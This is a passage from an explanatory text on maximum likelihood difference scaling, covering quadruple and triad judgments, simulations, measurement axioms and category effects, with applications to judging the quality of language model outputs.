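With exact percentages, we can recover the spacing by hand. D–E exceeds B–C by 1.77 and A–C by 1.06. A–C is A–B plus B–C, so A–B is 1.77 − 1.06 = 0.71. D–E also exceeds A–B by 1.41, so B–C is 1.41 − 1.06 = 0.35. From the top row, C–D is 0.71 + 0.35 = 1.06. Finally, D–E is 0.71 + 1.41 = 2.12.

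The four steps are therefore 0.71, 0.35, 1.06 and 2.12, in units of σ. Multiplying them by 1.41 gives the true differences, 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. We can check the steps against the comparison of A–B with C–E, which we have not yet used. They predict an x of 2.47 for it, which matches the table.

A real experiment can only estimate these percentages. If the person judged each of the five quadruples fifty times, the 250 judgments would place D halfway between A and E with a standard error of about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1. Fifty votes on every pair could not show that D is halfway. Comparisons with small steps are less precise. The estimated ratio of D–E to A–B, which is 3, would have a standard error of about 1, mostly because A–B is hard to estimate precisely. Maloney and Knoblauch say that most applications use ten or more stimuli, rather than five, and that nobody has systematically studied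 how accurate MLDS is with fewer than ten.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Eleven stimuli form 55 pairs, and there are 1,485 ways to compare two of those pairs. Experimenters usually show only the 330 quadruples in which the pairs do not overlap, meaning that both stimuli in one pair come before both stimuli in the other.

A person can correctly compare some overlapping pairs without any sense of how large the differences are. Suppose someone knows only that the answers improve from A to E. Asked whether A–B or A–C is the larger difference, they can say A–C because C comes after B. Asked about B–C and A–D, they can say A–D because it contains B–C. Knoblauch and Maloney warn that an experimenter who sees these correct judgments might conclude that the person was comparing differences. The order doesn't help with A–B and C–D, because they don't overlap.

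Leaving out the other comparisons loses little information. Four stimuli in order, A, B, C and D, can be split into two pairs in three ways. A–D must be a larger difference than B–C because it contains B–C. Comparing A–C with B–D is equivalent to comparing A–B with C–D, because A–C and B–D both include the interval from B to C, which cancels. Each set of four therefore gives one useful comparison, and eleven stimuli contain 330 such sets. In the remaining comparisons, the two pairs share a stimulus. The order of the stimuli determines the answer to two thirds of these, and the others are the triads that some experimenters use instead of quadruples.

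Experimenters also randomise the order of the trials and the position of each pair, in case an observer tends to favour the upper or lower pair.

### Judging correlation in scatterplots

Knoblauch and Maloney demonstrate the method with scatterplots. They made eleven plots of 100 points each, which differed only in the correlation between the two variables. The correlations were 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, plus 0.98. The observer saw one pair of plots above another and pressed a key to say which pair differed more in correlation.

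Judging all 330 non-overlapping quadruples took 10 to 12 minutes, or about two seconds per judgment. One of the two researchers did this three times, giving 990 judgments. The table compares the fitted scale with the squared correlation, which measures the share of variation in one variable that the other accounts for.

| Correlation | Fitted scale value | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
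| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.96 |

The scale is nearly flat from a correlation of 0 to 0.3, so the observer could barely tell those plots apart. Above 0.4 it stays close to the squared correlation. An increase of the same size, from 0.6 to 0.9, covers about two fifths of the whole scale.

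To see how precise these values were, Knoblauch and Maloney simulated 10,000 new sets of answers from the fitted model and refitted the scale to each. The standard errors for the lowest correlations were about 0.025, so the irregularity at the bottom of the scale is within sampling error. They also replaced the eleven separate values with a single power curve. The best exponent was 2.02, with a standard error of 0.06, but a statistical test rejected the curve for the whole range because it fits poorly at the low end. For this observer, perceived correlation is therefore the square of actual correlation only from about 0.4 upwards.

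Three of the 990 answers made little sense. In one, the observer judged that correlations of 0 and 0.1 differed more than correlations of 0.2 and 0.9. Knoblauch and Maloney suspect slips of the finger or lapses of attention, and the model fitted much better once they allowed for a small rate of such errors. Paid annotators reading long outputs would presumably make more of these errors.

The judgments also passed the six-point test of whether a difference scale is appropriate. The study shows that MLDS can produce a precise and sensible scale from less than forty minutes of work. But all the judgments came from one person, who had helped design the experiment, so they can't show how other people see scatterplots.

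### Gloss and compressed images

Vision scientists have since used MLDS to scale many visible qualities that are hard to quantify. *Difference scaling of gloss* (Obein, Knoblauch and Viénot, 2004) scaled ten black surfaces that ranged from matte to very shiny. Perceived gloss rose quickly at first, levelled off, and then rose quickly again. The curve had a similar shape for all six observers, whether they used one eye or both. A session of 210 trials took 45 minutes because someone had to swap real samples between trials. The same number of trials takes 5 to 15 minutes on a screen.

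Measuring image quality is the application of MLDS closest to scoring language model outputs. Engineers use algorithms to predict how good a compressed image will look, much as developers use reward models to predict how good an output will seem. They usually calibrate these algorithms against ratings. In *Optimizing Multiscale SSIM for Compression via MLDS*, Charrier, Knoblauch and colleagues (2012) object that people interpret rating scales differently, and that averaging over many images can hide flaws that appear only in some kinds of image. They used MLDS to assess MS-SSIM, a popular algorithm. In related work, Charrier, Knoblauch and colleagues (2011) showed that recalibrating the algorithm with MLDS judgments could improve its performance.

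This is a useful precedent for training an automatic score on judged differences. But the images can be ordered in advance by how heavily they are compressed, and a set of answers to a prompt has no comparable order. Standard MLDS assumes the order is known, though *A note on the nonmetric analysis of psychological intervals* (Bissett and Schneider, 1983) analyzes difference judgments for stimuli whose order is unknown. Crowdsourcing is less of an obstacle, since Maloney and Knoblauch cite a study that collected MLDS judgments from many people through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

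### Three objections to Thurstonian scales

Votes are simpler to collect than quadruple judgments, so MLDS must have some other advantage to be worth using. Knoblauch and Maloney argue that Thurstonian scales depend too much on the assumed shape of the noise, need closely spaced stimuli and many trials, and have no clear meaning.

People have long criticised the assumption that noise is normal. Adams and Messick recount in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models* that Stevens called the use of variability to equalise the units of a scale "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales", the rope being the assumption of normality. MLDS also assumes normal noise, but Maloney and Yang recovered nearly the same scales when they varied the true shape of the noise and kept fitting the model as if it were normal.

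The five answers show why. If we mistakenly use a logistic curve to convert the percentages in the quadruple table and repeat the calculation by hand, D lands at 0.51 on the scale from 0 to 1, close to its true position of 0.5. Making the same mistake with exact vote shares against A puts D at 0.32. The four quadruples in the calculation have majorities between 64% and 96%, where the two curves have similar shapes. The votes for D and E over A are nearly unanimous, and the curves are very different in that range.

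But votes on close pairs are just as robust. If we add two evenly spaced answers between D and E and use only votes between neighbours, the logistic curve again puts D at 0.51. The objection applies mainly to items that are far apart.

Thurstonian scaling needs close items, because unanimous votes don't show how far apart two items are. MLDS allows the stimuli to be far apart, but some of the differences between them must be similar enough in size that people hesitate over which is larger. If E were at 30 instead of 6, D–E would be 27 and every other step at most 1.5. People would then choose the pair containing E every time, and would do the same if D–E were 270.

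Knoblauch and Maloney's further objection, that Thurstonian scaling needs many more trials, does not hold for the five answers. With two extra answers between D and E, 250 votes spread evenly over neighbouring pairs would place D with a standard error of about 0.05. The same number of quadruple judgments gave 0.06, and each requires reading four answers instead of two. The objection is stronger for wider ranges. Linking two items forty units apart by mixed votes would take dozens of items in between, whereas MLDS could span the range with about ten, as long as the steps between them were similar in size. The objection is also stronger when nobody can produce the intermediate items, which may often be the case with texts.

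Knoblauch and Maloney consider the unclear meaning of Thurstonian scales the most serious problem with them, and this is their most convincing objection. To convert a vote share into the size of a perceived difference, researchers must also assume how barely noticeable steps add up. In a quadruple judgment, people judge the size of differences directly, so researchers have to assume much less.

Not everyone accepts that MLDS measures something separate from discrimination. Aguilar and colleagues discuss an argument that its scales also reflect accumulated sensitivity to small changes. They also use simulations to test whether the method can recover a known transducer when the noise is unequal.

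Ratios on an MLDS scale may not match the ratios people perceive. Teti, Turton and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*, consider the possibility that a large difference looks smaller than the sum of the smaller differences within it. They call this diminishing returns, and the usual form of MLDS does not allow for it. Suppose D–E feels only twice as large as A–B to someone, although three steps the size of A–B would fit inside it. If all large differences shrink in the same way, the shrinkage won't change how this person ranks the differences. "Three times as large" on an MLDS scale therefore means that three of the smaller steps, laid end to end, would match the larger one, even if the person wouldn't call it three times as large.

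## The method of triads, and whether noise distorts the scale

A triad judgment requires someone to read three language model outputs instead of the four in a quadruple judgment. Given answers B, D and E in order of quality, the person says whether the step from B to D or the step from D to E is larger. MLDS treats this as a quadruple judgment in which both pairs contain D.

The psychologist Warren Torgerson introduced a different method of triads in 1952, building on the report *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Multidimensional Scaling*. Any of the three items can serve as the standard, and the person says which of the other two is more different from it. Torgerson wanted to map stimuli that vary in several ways at once, as colours do, so the method doesn't assume that the items lie on a line or that anyone knows their order. In an MLDS triad, the items have a known order and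 the middle one is always the standard.

Torgerson's comparisons show how much longer one distance is than another, but not how long either is. Suppose they show that A–C is 0.5 longer than A–B, which is 0.5 longer than B–C. The distances could be 1.5, 1 and 0.5, or they could be 11.5, 11 and 10.5. Torgerson chose between such sets by checking which set fits together in space. If the answers lie on a line, A–B and B–C must add up to A–C, which rules out the second set.

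*Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* reports that critics found this method ad hoc. The method assumes that perceived distances are normally distributed, but a distance can't be less than zero. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, a true distance of 0.5 would come out negative 31% of the time.

Torgerson's question is also a poor way to ask about preference strength, because a formal answer and a chatty one can be very different but equally good. A triad question about outputs should therefore ask about quality, for example which step is the bigger improvement.

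### The middle answer counts twice

Suppose the noise comes from the readings, so each answer seems a little better or worse than usual on a given occasion. If v is an answer's perceived value on that occasion, the person's judgment depends on

$$\Delta = (v_E - v_D) - (v_D - v_B) = v_E - 2v_D + v_B$$

When D seems better than usual, B–D looks longer and D–E looks shorter, so the error in D counts twice in Δ, which quadruples its variance. If the noise in each answer has a variance of σ², the variance of Δ is σ² + 4σ² + σ² = 6σ², and its standard deviation is √6 σ, or about 2.45σ. In a quadruple judgment, where no answer counts twice, the standard deviation is 2σ.

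In the five-answer example σ is 0.71, so the standard deviation is 1.73 for a triad and 1.41 for a quadruple. D–E is 1 unit larger than B–D, so the person judges D–E to be larger with probability Φ(1/1.73), or 0.72. For a quadruple whose two differences also differ by 1 unit, the probability would be 0.76.

This extra noise cancels the saving in reading. When judgments split almost evenly, three triad judgments (nine texts) provide about as much information as two quadruple judgments (eight texts). But if most of the noise arises when the person weighs one difference against the other, as the original MLDS model assumes, triads are no noisier than quadruples and do save reading.

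The calculation also assumes that the perceived values stay in the right order, but C may occasionally seem worse than A. Men and colleagues use an exact formula that allows for this. For A, B and C, it gives a 60% chance that the person judges A–B to be larger than B–C, compared with 61% from the simpler calculation. In their simulation of 20,000 responses, scales from MLDS and from the exact formula both correlated at 0.99 with the true values.

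### Testing MLDS on simulated observers

MLDS assumes that noise is constant along the scale. This may be false for model outputs, since readers might be consistent about poor answers and less consistent about ambitious ones. Unequal noise can badly distort a Thurstonian scale, as in the handwriting example.

Triad judgments should be less vulnerable to distortion from noise. The steps A–C and C–D are both 1.5 units long, so someone comparing them will choose each about half the time, however large the noise is. On other triads, more noise pushes the judgments closer to an even split but doesn't change which step the person chooses more often.

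Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protection works by simulating observers with transducers they had chosen and checking whether MLDS could recover those transducers. Each simulated experiment used ten evenly spaced intensities, which make 120 triads. The observer judged every triad ten times, giving 1,200 trials. A real volunteer would typically need two one-hour sessions to complete that many.

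One transducer was logarithmic and seven were power laws, with exponents from 0.33 to 3. A power law is compressive if its exponent is below 1, so that it flattens as intensity rises, and expansive if its exponent is above 1, so that it gets steeper. The noise was either additive, with the same size everywhere, or multiplicative, growing in proportion to perceived magnitude. The researchers ran 100 simulations of each combination. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error as a percentage of the full scale.

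| Transducer and noise | Error with the least noise | Error with the most noise |
|---|---|---|
| All transducers, additive noise | 0.2–2.7% | 4.3–5.4% |
| Compressive or linear, multiplicative noise | 0.2–2.4% | 4.6–6.0% |
| Exponent of 2 or 3, multiplicative noise | 0.7–2.4% | 9.8–16.4% |

The most important test used observers with different transducers but identical Weber fractions, so a discrimination experiment couldn't tell them apart. MLDS could distinguish them, and its scales were close to the true ones except when the transducer was strongly expansive.

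### Why the low end dips

With strongly expansive transducers and multiplicative noise, the fitted scale was too low at low and middle intensities and sometimes fell below zero. Aguilar and colleagues suspect this happens because MLDS fits a single noise level to the whole scale.

We can see how in their most extreme case, where the exponent is 3 and the noise is 60% of perceived magnitude. The three lowest intensities have perceived magnitudes of 0, 0.001 and 0.011. The second step is only 0.008 longer than the first, but there is so little noise that the observer judges it to be longer 89% of the time. The three highest intensities have perceived magnitudes of 0.47, 0.70 and 1. The second step is now 0.066 longer than the first, eight times the difference at the low end, but the observer judges it to be longer only 52% of the time because the noise is much greater.

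If MLDS assumes the same noise level for both triads, it can fit the more consistent judgments at the bottom only by exaggerating the difference between the steps there. Because the lowest stimulus is fixed at 0, the fit makes the second step longer than the first by placing the second stimulus below 0.

Aguilar and colleagues consider this a minor problem for research on basic vision, where most transducers are compressive or linear. But they mention perceived image quality under JPEG compression as one exception, and image quality is closer to output quality than brightness is. Although outputs have no physical intensity, a similar problem could arise if readers judged several almost equally poor answers very consistently and a few much better ones less consistently.

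The researchers recommend a pilot test to choose stimuli that people can tell apart. They also say negative values can reveal the bias, but this works only if the order of the stimuli is known. With language model outputs, a negative value could instead mean the experimenter was wrong about which output is worst.

### Does MLDS only add up noticeable steps?

Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli argued in 2024 that scales like those from MLDS reflect accumulated sensitivity, meaning that a difference seems large because it contains many just noticeable differences. If so, MLDS does not measure the transducer independently. They prefer to estimate it from ratings. They looked for a type of noise that would reconcile people's ratings with their ability to discriminate in data from five studies of vision, hearing and taste.

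Aguilar and colleagues object that ratings also depend on how people use numbers. They point out that their simulated observers had identical sensitivity but different MLDS scales, which could not happen if the scales only re-expressed sensitivity.

That answers the claim about the method well, but it doesn't show how real people judge differences. The simulated observers compared perceived magnitudes because the researchers programmed them to. A real person might judge a difference by how many noticeable steps it seems to contain. MLDS would then produce a scale of accumulated sensitivity, and the model might fit just as well. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that real observers may not follow the model, and suggest looking for a case where ratings and MLDS give different transducers, then comparing both with discrimination thresholds.

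Questions about outputs carry a similar risk. A reader asked "How sure are you that this answer is better?" may be completely sure that a trivial correction is an improvement. To measure preference strength, researchers should instead ask how much better the answer is.

### Comparing scales with thresholds

If noise is constant, people should be best at detecting small changes where the MLDS scale is steepest, because a small change in the stimulus there makes a large change in perceived magnitude. Finding this pattern would show that judgments of large differences can predict how well people detect small ones, but it would not settle the dispute with Zhou and colleagues, whose view predicts the same pattern.

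An early success involved the watercolor effect, an illusion in which a thin coloured outline seems to tint the area inside it. In *Quantifying the watercolor effect*, Devinck and Knoblauch showed observers three such figures at a time, with inner outlines of different brightness. The resulting MLDS scales agreed with the observers' sensitivity in a separate forced-choice task.

A 2017 experiment had more mixed results. In *Comparing sensitivity estimates from MLDS and forced-choice methods in a slant-from-texture experiment*, Aguilar, Wichmann and Maertens showed eight observers polka-dotted surfaces slanted by up to 70 degrees. Each observer made 840 triad judgments in about 45 minutes, and 2,560 ordinary comparisons in three hours. Thresholds from the two methods agreed, within their margins of error, in 78 of 144 cases (54%). Agreement ranged from 94% for one observer to 14% for another.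 In simulations where the observer followed the MLDS model, the methods agreed more than 90% of the time.

MLDS implied that the two observers with the least agreement could detect smaller differences than they could. The researchers show that one observer's results would match better if the perceived slants of different surfaces tended to rise and fall together, but they know of no way to test whether this happened. MLDS also made its thresholds look too precise. In the simulations, 95% confidence intervals contained the true threshold at most 90% of the time, and only 50% to 60% of the time where the transducer was nearly flat.

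Shooner and Mullen (2022), in *Linking perceived to physical contrast*, found a discrepancy in the opposite direction. Four observers judged the contrast of five kinds of striped pattern. The transducers from MLDS and from discrimination had similar compressive shapes, but the estimated noise was higher in MLDS for every observer and every pattern. They attribute the higher noise to the MLDS task being harder. They also fitted a version of MLDS in which noise grows along the scale, and it predicted held-out judgments no better than the constant-noise version.

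Both groups converted triad noise to the noise of a single stimulus by dividing by 2, the factor for quadruples, as if observers perceived the middle stimulus separately for each step. If one perception served for both steps, the factor should be 2.45, and Shooner and Mullen's estimates of MLDS noise would be 22% too high. This error is too small to explain their main example, where MLDS noise was more than twice as high. In the slant experiment, the correction would make the two worst mismatches larger.

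*Asymmetries between achromatic increments and decrements* (Shi and Eskew, 2024) provides the best evidence that the shape of an MLDS scale is meaningful. Five observers compared squares that were lighter or darker than a grey background. For lighter squares, the scale gradually flattened. For darker squares, it was steep, then flatter, then steep again, which implies that thresholds should rise with contrast and then fall, as they did. The scales accounted for 84% to 94% of the variation in thresholds for lighter squares and 55% to 75% for darker ones.

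To make these predictions, Shi and Eskew had to fit one constant for lighter squares and another for darker ones. In theory both should be 1.29, but the fitted values averaged 0.47 and 0.27, so observers could detect much smaller differences than the MLDS noise implied. Judging differences may add noise, or the extra squares on the screen may have made discrimination easier, but neither explains why the two constants differ.

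The shape of a scale therefore seems to carry over between tasks better than the amount of noise does. A developer could not safely use the noise in difference judgments to predict how often readers will choose one output over another, and would need to ask for choices as well as difference judgments.

Even the shape may not carry over when a large difference crosses a boundary between categories. Li and Nagai report in *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* that such boundaries matter more as colour differences grow. Model outputs also have category boundaries, such as the one between a refusal and a partial answer. Judgments about two partial answers may not predict how large the step from a refusal to a partial answer will seem.

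### "More similar" and "more different"

In a 2023 study of wording, Shi and Eskew asked observers to choose the more similar pair of squares in half the sessions and the more different pair in the other half. Most observers' scales were the same either way. But for some, choosing the more different pair produced scales that grew steeper with contrast, for both lighter and darker squares. These scales did not predict those observers' discrimination thresholds.

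Shi and Eskew suggest that the wording may have changed which aspect of the squares people attended to. One possible cause is a shortcut that Aguilar, Wichmann and Maertens had noticed in earlier experiments, where some observers chose the pair containing the most slanted surface instead of the pair with the larger difference. Someone who does this treats every step as longer than the one before, so their scale would keep getting steeper. To prevent this, the researchers first showed observers a few obvious triads with the correct answers.

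This shortcut would be hard to detect with the five answers. Someone who always chose the step containing the best answer would be right in seven of the ten triads. In the other three, the two steps are equal (A, C, D and A, D, E) or the lower step is longer (A, B, C). Adding triads with one poor answer and two excellent ones would make the shortcut easier to detect.

Asking which pair is more similar creates a different problem with texts. Two recipes may be almost identical but differ greatly in quality because one contains a poisonous mushroom. It would be safer to mention quality in both versions of the question, by asking "Which step is the bigger improvement?" and "Which two answers are closer in quality?" Giving some readers both versions would show whether the wording changes the scale.

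### Making small differences easier to see

Researchers who study image quality use triads, which they call triplets, to measure damage that is hard to see. In the main experiment by Men and colleagues, people saw an original image between two damaged copies and said which copy was more similar to the original. Since the original has no damage, this amounts to an ordinary vote on which copy is less damaged. People could answer "not sure", which the analysis counted as half a vote for each copy. In a second experiment, the middle image could itself be damaged.

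The researchers also exaggerated the damage, a technique they call boosting. They doubled the colour differences between each copy and the middle image, enlarged part of the picture, or alternated each copy with the middle image eight times a second so that the differences flickered. They collected more than 1.7 million responses online and found that boosting made people more sensitive to small differences, so fewer judgments gave the same accuracy. Boosting also made the damage seem worse, so they developed a way to convert the results back to the ordinary scale.

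A labelling tool could similarly highlight the words that differ between two outputs. This would help readers notice a changed dosage or a missing "not", but it might also make a trivial edit seem important. To correct for that, a developer would need judgments of some of the same outputs without highlighting.

Showing readers a reference answer is riskier if they are asked which output is closer to it. Unlike a compressed image, which can't be better than the original, an output can be better than the reference answer, and its improvements would then count against it. Readers can still use a reference to check facts if they are asked which output is better.

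## Testing whether judged differences form a scale

MLDS produces scale values from any set of answers, including answers that no scale could explain. Researchers therefore need a way to check whether a person's judgments fit a scale. The usual checks are axioms, conditions that judgments of differences must meet before they can be represented as distances along a line. David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky set out the standard version in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971).

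### What a scale requires

Let ab stand for the step from item a to item b. We write ab ≿ cd if a person judges the first step to be at least as large as the second, and ab ≻ cd if they judge it strictly larger. Steps have a direction, so a step from a better item to a worse one is negative.

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Consistent ordering | Either ab ≿ cd or cd ≿ ab; and if ab ≿ cd and cd ≿ ef, then ab ≿ ef |
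| Three-point condition | If a < b < c, then ac ≻ ab and ac ≻ bc |
| Six-point condition | If ab ≿ a′b′ and bc ≿ b′c′, then ac ≿ a′c′ |
| Quadruple condition | If ab ≿ cd, then ac ≿ bd |

Consistent ordering means that if people judge one step larger than a second, and the second larger than a third, they also judge the first larger than the third. The three-point condition requires a whole step to be larger than either of its parts. Researchers seldom test this condition because, according to Knoblauch and Maloney, showing that people can put the items themselves in the right order is enough.

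The six-point condition tests whether steps add up. In the five-answer example, C–D is larger than A–B, and D–E is larger than B–C. Joining the two larger steps gives C–E, and joining the two smaller ones gives A–C. To satisfy the condition, the person must judge C–E larger than A–C.

The quadruple condition follows from adding ψ_c − ψ_b to both sides of ψ_b − ψ_a ≥ ψ_d − ψ_c, which gives ψ_c − ψ_a ≥ ψ_d − ψ_b. Together with consistent ordering, the quadruple condition implies the six-point condition. If ab ≿ a′b′ and bc ≿ b′c′, the quadruple condition gives aa′ ≿ bb′ and bb′ ≿ cc′. Consistent ordering then gives aa′ ≿ cc′, and the quadruple condition, applied again, gives ac ≿ a′c′.

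Baccelli and Mongin (2016) point out in *Choice-based cardinal utility* that even someone who meets every condition might be comparing ratios instead of differences. Replacing each ψ with e^ψ and ranking the steps by the ratios of the new numbers gives the same order as ranking them by the differences between the original numbers.

Asking judges to compare one pair of stimuli with another can help test whether judged differences form a scale. In *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison* (1978), Hagerty and Birnbaum asked judges for ratios and differences between two stimuli, and then for comparisons between pairs, such as ratios of differences and differences of differences. One set of scale values fitted all six tasks on the assumption that judges always compared two stimuli by subtracting, even when asked for a ratio.

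### A violation with two kinds of improvement

Suppose we have six new answers. Going from A to B improves tone by 2 units, and going from B to C improves accuracy by 2. Going from A′ to B′ improves accuracy by 1.9, and going from B′ to C′ improves it by another 1.9.

Suppose a reader judges differences by straight-line distance, as if tone and accuracy were the two axes of a map. A–B and B–C are each 2 units long, and A′–B′ and B′–C′ are each 1.9, so the reader judges A–B larger than A′–B′ and B–C larger than B′–C′. A–B and B–C meet at a right angle, so the distance from A to C is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83. A′, B′ and C′ lie in order on a straight line, so the distance from A′ to C′ is 3.8. The reader therefore judges A′–C′ larger than A–C, which violates the six-point condition. No scale that gives each answer a single number can reproduce all three judgments.

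A reader who adds up the improvements would judge A–C to be 4 units and A′–C′ to be 3.8, which meets the condition. The wording of the question could affect whether a reader adds up improvements or makes straight-line judgments. Asking how different two answers are seems more likely to produce straight-line judgments than asking how much better one is.

Knoblauch and Maloney give a geometric version of the same failure. If the stimuli lie along an arc of a circle and people judge the difference between two stimuli by the length of the straight line between them, the six-point condition holds, because equal arcs have equal chords. On an ellipse the curvature varies, so two consecutive steps in one place can match two in another, while the straight lines spanning each pair of steps differ in length. In their drawing, those lines have lengths 0.57 and 0.63.

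### Allowing for noise

If people made no errors, a single violation would rule out a scale. But people sometimes violate the six-point condition by accident, especially when the steps are close in size. If all three comparisons are coin tosses, two of the eight equally likely patterns of answers are violations, so the person violates the condition 25% of the time. For the steps C–D–E and A–B–C in the five-answer example, the figure is only about 2%.

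Maloney and Yang therefore compare each person with a simulated observer who obeys the model. Knoblauch and Maloney describe the procedure. The researcher fits an MLDS scale, then finds every set of three comparisons in the data that could violate the six-point condition. For each set, the fitted scale and noise give a probability of violation, p. If the person violated the condition V times and met it S times, the probability of that result is

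$$\binom{V+S}{V}\,p^{V}(1-p)^{S}$$

Multiplying these probabilities over all the sets gives one number for the person. The researcher then runs the experiment many times on the simulated observer, who has the same scale values and noise, and calculates the same number each time. If the person's number is lower than 95% of the simulated ones, the researcher rejects the scale. This test is called a parametric bootstrap.

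Passing the axiom test is limited evidence that someone's judged differences form a scale. Someone who pressed keys at random would usually pass, because their simulated counterpart would be equally random. The problem would show up in their fitted noise, which would be very large.

The test can also miss real violations. If the straight-line reader has the same noise as the person in the five-answer example, they would violate the condition on the tone and accuracy answers 27% of the time. A reader who adds up the improvements would violate it 25% of the time through noise alone, so telling the two readers apart by counting violations would take thousands of repetitions. The comparison of the two wholes is much more informative, since the straight-line reader would choose A′–C′ 75% of the time and the adding reader 44%. A researcher should therefore count violations and also check how well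 the scale predicts individual comparisons.

### When large differences shrink

Under the diminishing returns that Teti and colleagues describe, people perceive large differences as smaller than they are. For example, if the perceived size of a difference is the square root of its true size, then in the five-answer example A–B still feels like 1, but D–E feels like 1.73 instead of 3, and A–E feels like 2.45 instead of 6.

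Testing the axioms can't reveal this in a person whose judgments have no noise, because the order of the differences stays the same. Teti and colleagues prove that the six-point condition still holds after any such shrinking, as long as a larger true difference always feels larger. On a circle, for example, a chord is shorter than its arc, but longer arcs have longer chords, up to half the circle.

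When judgments are noisy, shrinking does affect how often people choose each pair. D–E is 2 units longer than A–B, and B–E is 2 units longer than A–D, so under standard MLDS people should choose the longer difference 92% of the time in both comparisons. If people instead perceive the square root of each difference, and the noise level still leads them to choose D–E over A–B 92% of the time, they will choose B–E over A–D only 83% of the time. About 220 judgments of each comparison would give an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Experimenters usually leave out the comparison of A–D with B–E because under standard MLDS it repeats the comparison of A–B with D–E, but this test needs both.

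Teti and colleagues apply this idea to triads by replacing each difference in the MLDS formula with f(difference), where f is a flexible curve they estimate from the data. A curve that flattens out means diminishing returns. They also use a simpler check, testing whether people become less accurate as the two differences in a triad get larger while the gap between them stays the same.

The researchers tested both methods on simulated observers who judged 320 triads, with 25 to 300 responses per triad. The simple check correctly identified diminishing returns, increasing returns and ordinary addition, unless noise was high and responses were few. Estimated curves with only four adjustable points were closest to the true ones. But the curves that made the data most probable were not reliably the closest, so the researchers recommend judging a curve by how accurately it predicts people's answers.

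The researchers then reanalysed triads from three earlier experiments. The table shows how often each model predicted answers they had held back from the fitting.

| Experiment | Standard MLDS scale | Scale plus curve | Conclusion of Teti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watercolor illusion | 86% | 76% | Weak evidence against addition |
| Slanted surfaces | 93% | 64% | Strong evidence for addition |
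| Lightness, in five viewing conditions | About chance, 59% at best | Slightly above 70% | Strong evidence of diminishing returns |

For the watercolor illusion, the standard scale's errors varied with the size of the differences, and including the curve removed this pattern. Together, these results are the evidence against addition.

These results are hard to trust. A straight line is one of the shapes the curve can take, so adding the curve should barely reduce accuracy even if differences add up perfectly. A fall from 93% to 64% suggests a problem with the fitting and is not good evidence for addition. The researchers also estimated the standard scale first, assuming addition, and then fitted the curve to it. The near-chance result for lightness is odd too, since the experimenters who collected those data reported that their MLDS scales predicted how people matched the appearance of different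 patches.

Some researchers have proposed that a large colour difference is the accumulation of small ones along a path between the two colours. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* traces this idea through several decades of work. It implies that differences along the shortest path add up, which is inconsistent with diminishing returns. In an earlier online study of shades of grey, Teti and several of the same colleagues collected 250 to 300 responses per triad and reported strong evidence of diminishing returns. Protonotarios, Johnston and Griffin compared large differences in the orderliness of dot patterns with small steps, and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Difference magnitude is not measured by discrimination steps* (2016). Teti and colleagues regard that study as inconclusive because its analysis assumed that differences add up.

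### Large colour differences and category boundaries

Accuracy can fall for large differences even if they do not shrink. In the square-root example, accuracy fell from 92% to 83%. The same fall would occur without any shrinking if the noise were 45% greater when people compared the larger differences.

Li and Nagai found such a fall in *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*. Seven observers looked at three coloured squares and judged whether the left pair or the right pair differed more. The colours came from 32 points around a circle of hues. Li and Nagai suspected that one scale might not fit every size of difference, so they fitted small and large differences separately. The estimated noise was 0.03 for small differences and 0.09 for large ones.

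The scales also had different shapes. For large differences, observers were especially sensitive near four of the six boundaries between colour names, such as the one between green and blue. These peaks were weaker for small differences. Li and Nagai modelled sensitivity as a smooth baseline plus a bump at each boundary. All six bumps were above zero for large differences, but only two were for small ones, and the average bump was significantly larger for large differences. Li and Nagai suggest that people find large colour differences hard to judge by eye and rely more on whether the colours have different names.

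The evidence is suggestive but not strong. In a hue-by-hue comparison of small and large differences, sensitivity differed significantly at only two of 31 hues. Two of the boundaries had no clear peak after correction for ordinary colour discrimination.

If the effect is real, it is a more serious problem for a scale than diminishing returns, because it can change the order of differences. Suppose a curt refusal, a polite refusal and a partial answer are spaced 1 unit apart, and three more helpful answers are spaced 1.1 units apart. Suppose also that a reader ignores the boundary between refusing and helping when judging small differences, but adds 1 unit to any difference of 2 or more that crosses it. The reader then judges each step in the first set to be smaller than each step in the second, but judges the whole difference across the first set to be larger, at 3 units against 2.2. This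 violates the six-point condition. If the reader added 1 unit to every difference that crossed the boundary, the condition would hold, because the scale would just have a larger step there.

### Can people order differences in preference?

Economists argued for much of the twentieth century about the more basic question of whether comparing differences in preference means anything. Baccelli and Mongin trace the dispute to the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who suggested in 1909 that a consumer could tell which of two changes would bring more satisfaction. Pareto thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. In 1934 Oskar Lange tried to use them to build a measure of utility, an economist's term for the value someone places on an outcome. Lange's proof was faulty, and the mathematician Franz Alt supplied a sound one two years later.

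The economist R. G. D. Allen objected in 1935 that comparisons of preference strength can't be expressed through acts of choice. If someone buys coffee instead of tea, an observer learns that they prefer coffee, but not whether that preference is stronger than their preference for cake over bread. The only evidence would be introspection, and most economists came to think that economics should rely on choices.

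Suppes and Winet (1955) tried to revive the idea in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*. They stated eleven axioms, including consistent ordering, a version of the three-point condition and a version of the six-point condition. They proved that if someone's judgments satisfy all eleven, each alternative x can have a number φ(x) such that the difference between x and y is no greater than the difference between z and w exactly when

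$$|\varphi(x) - \varphi(y)| \le |\varphi(z) - \varphi(w)|$$

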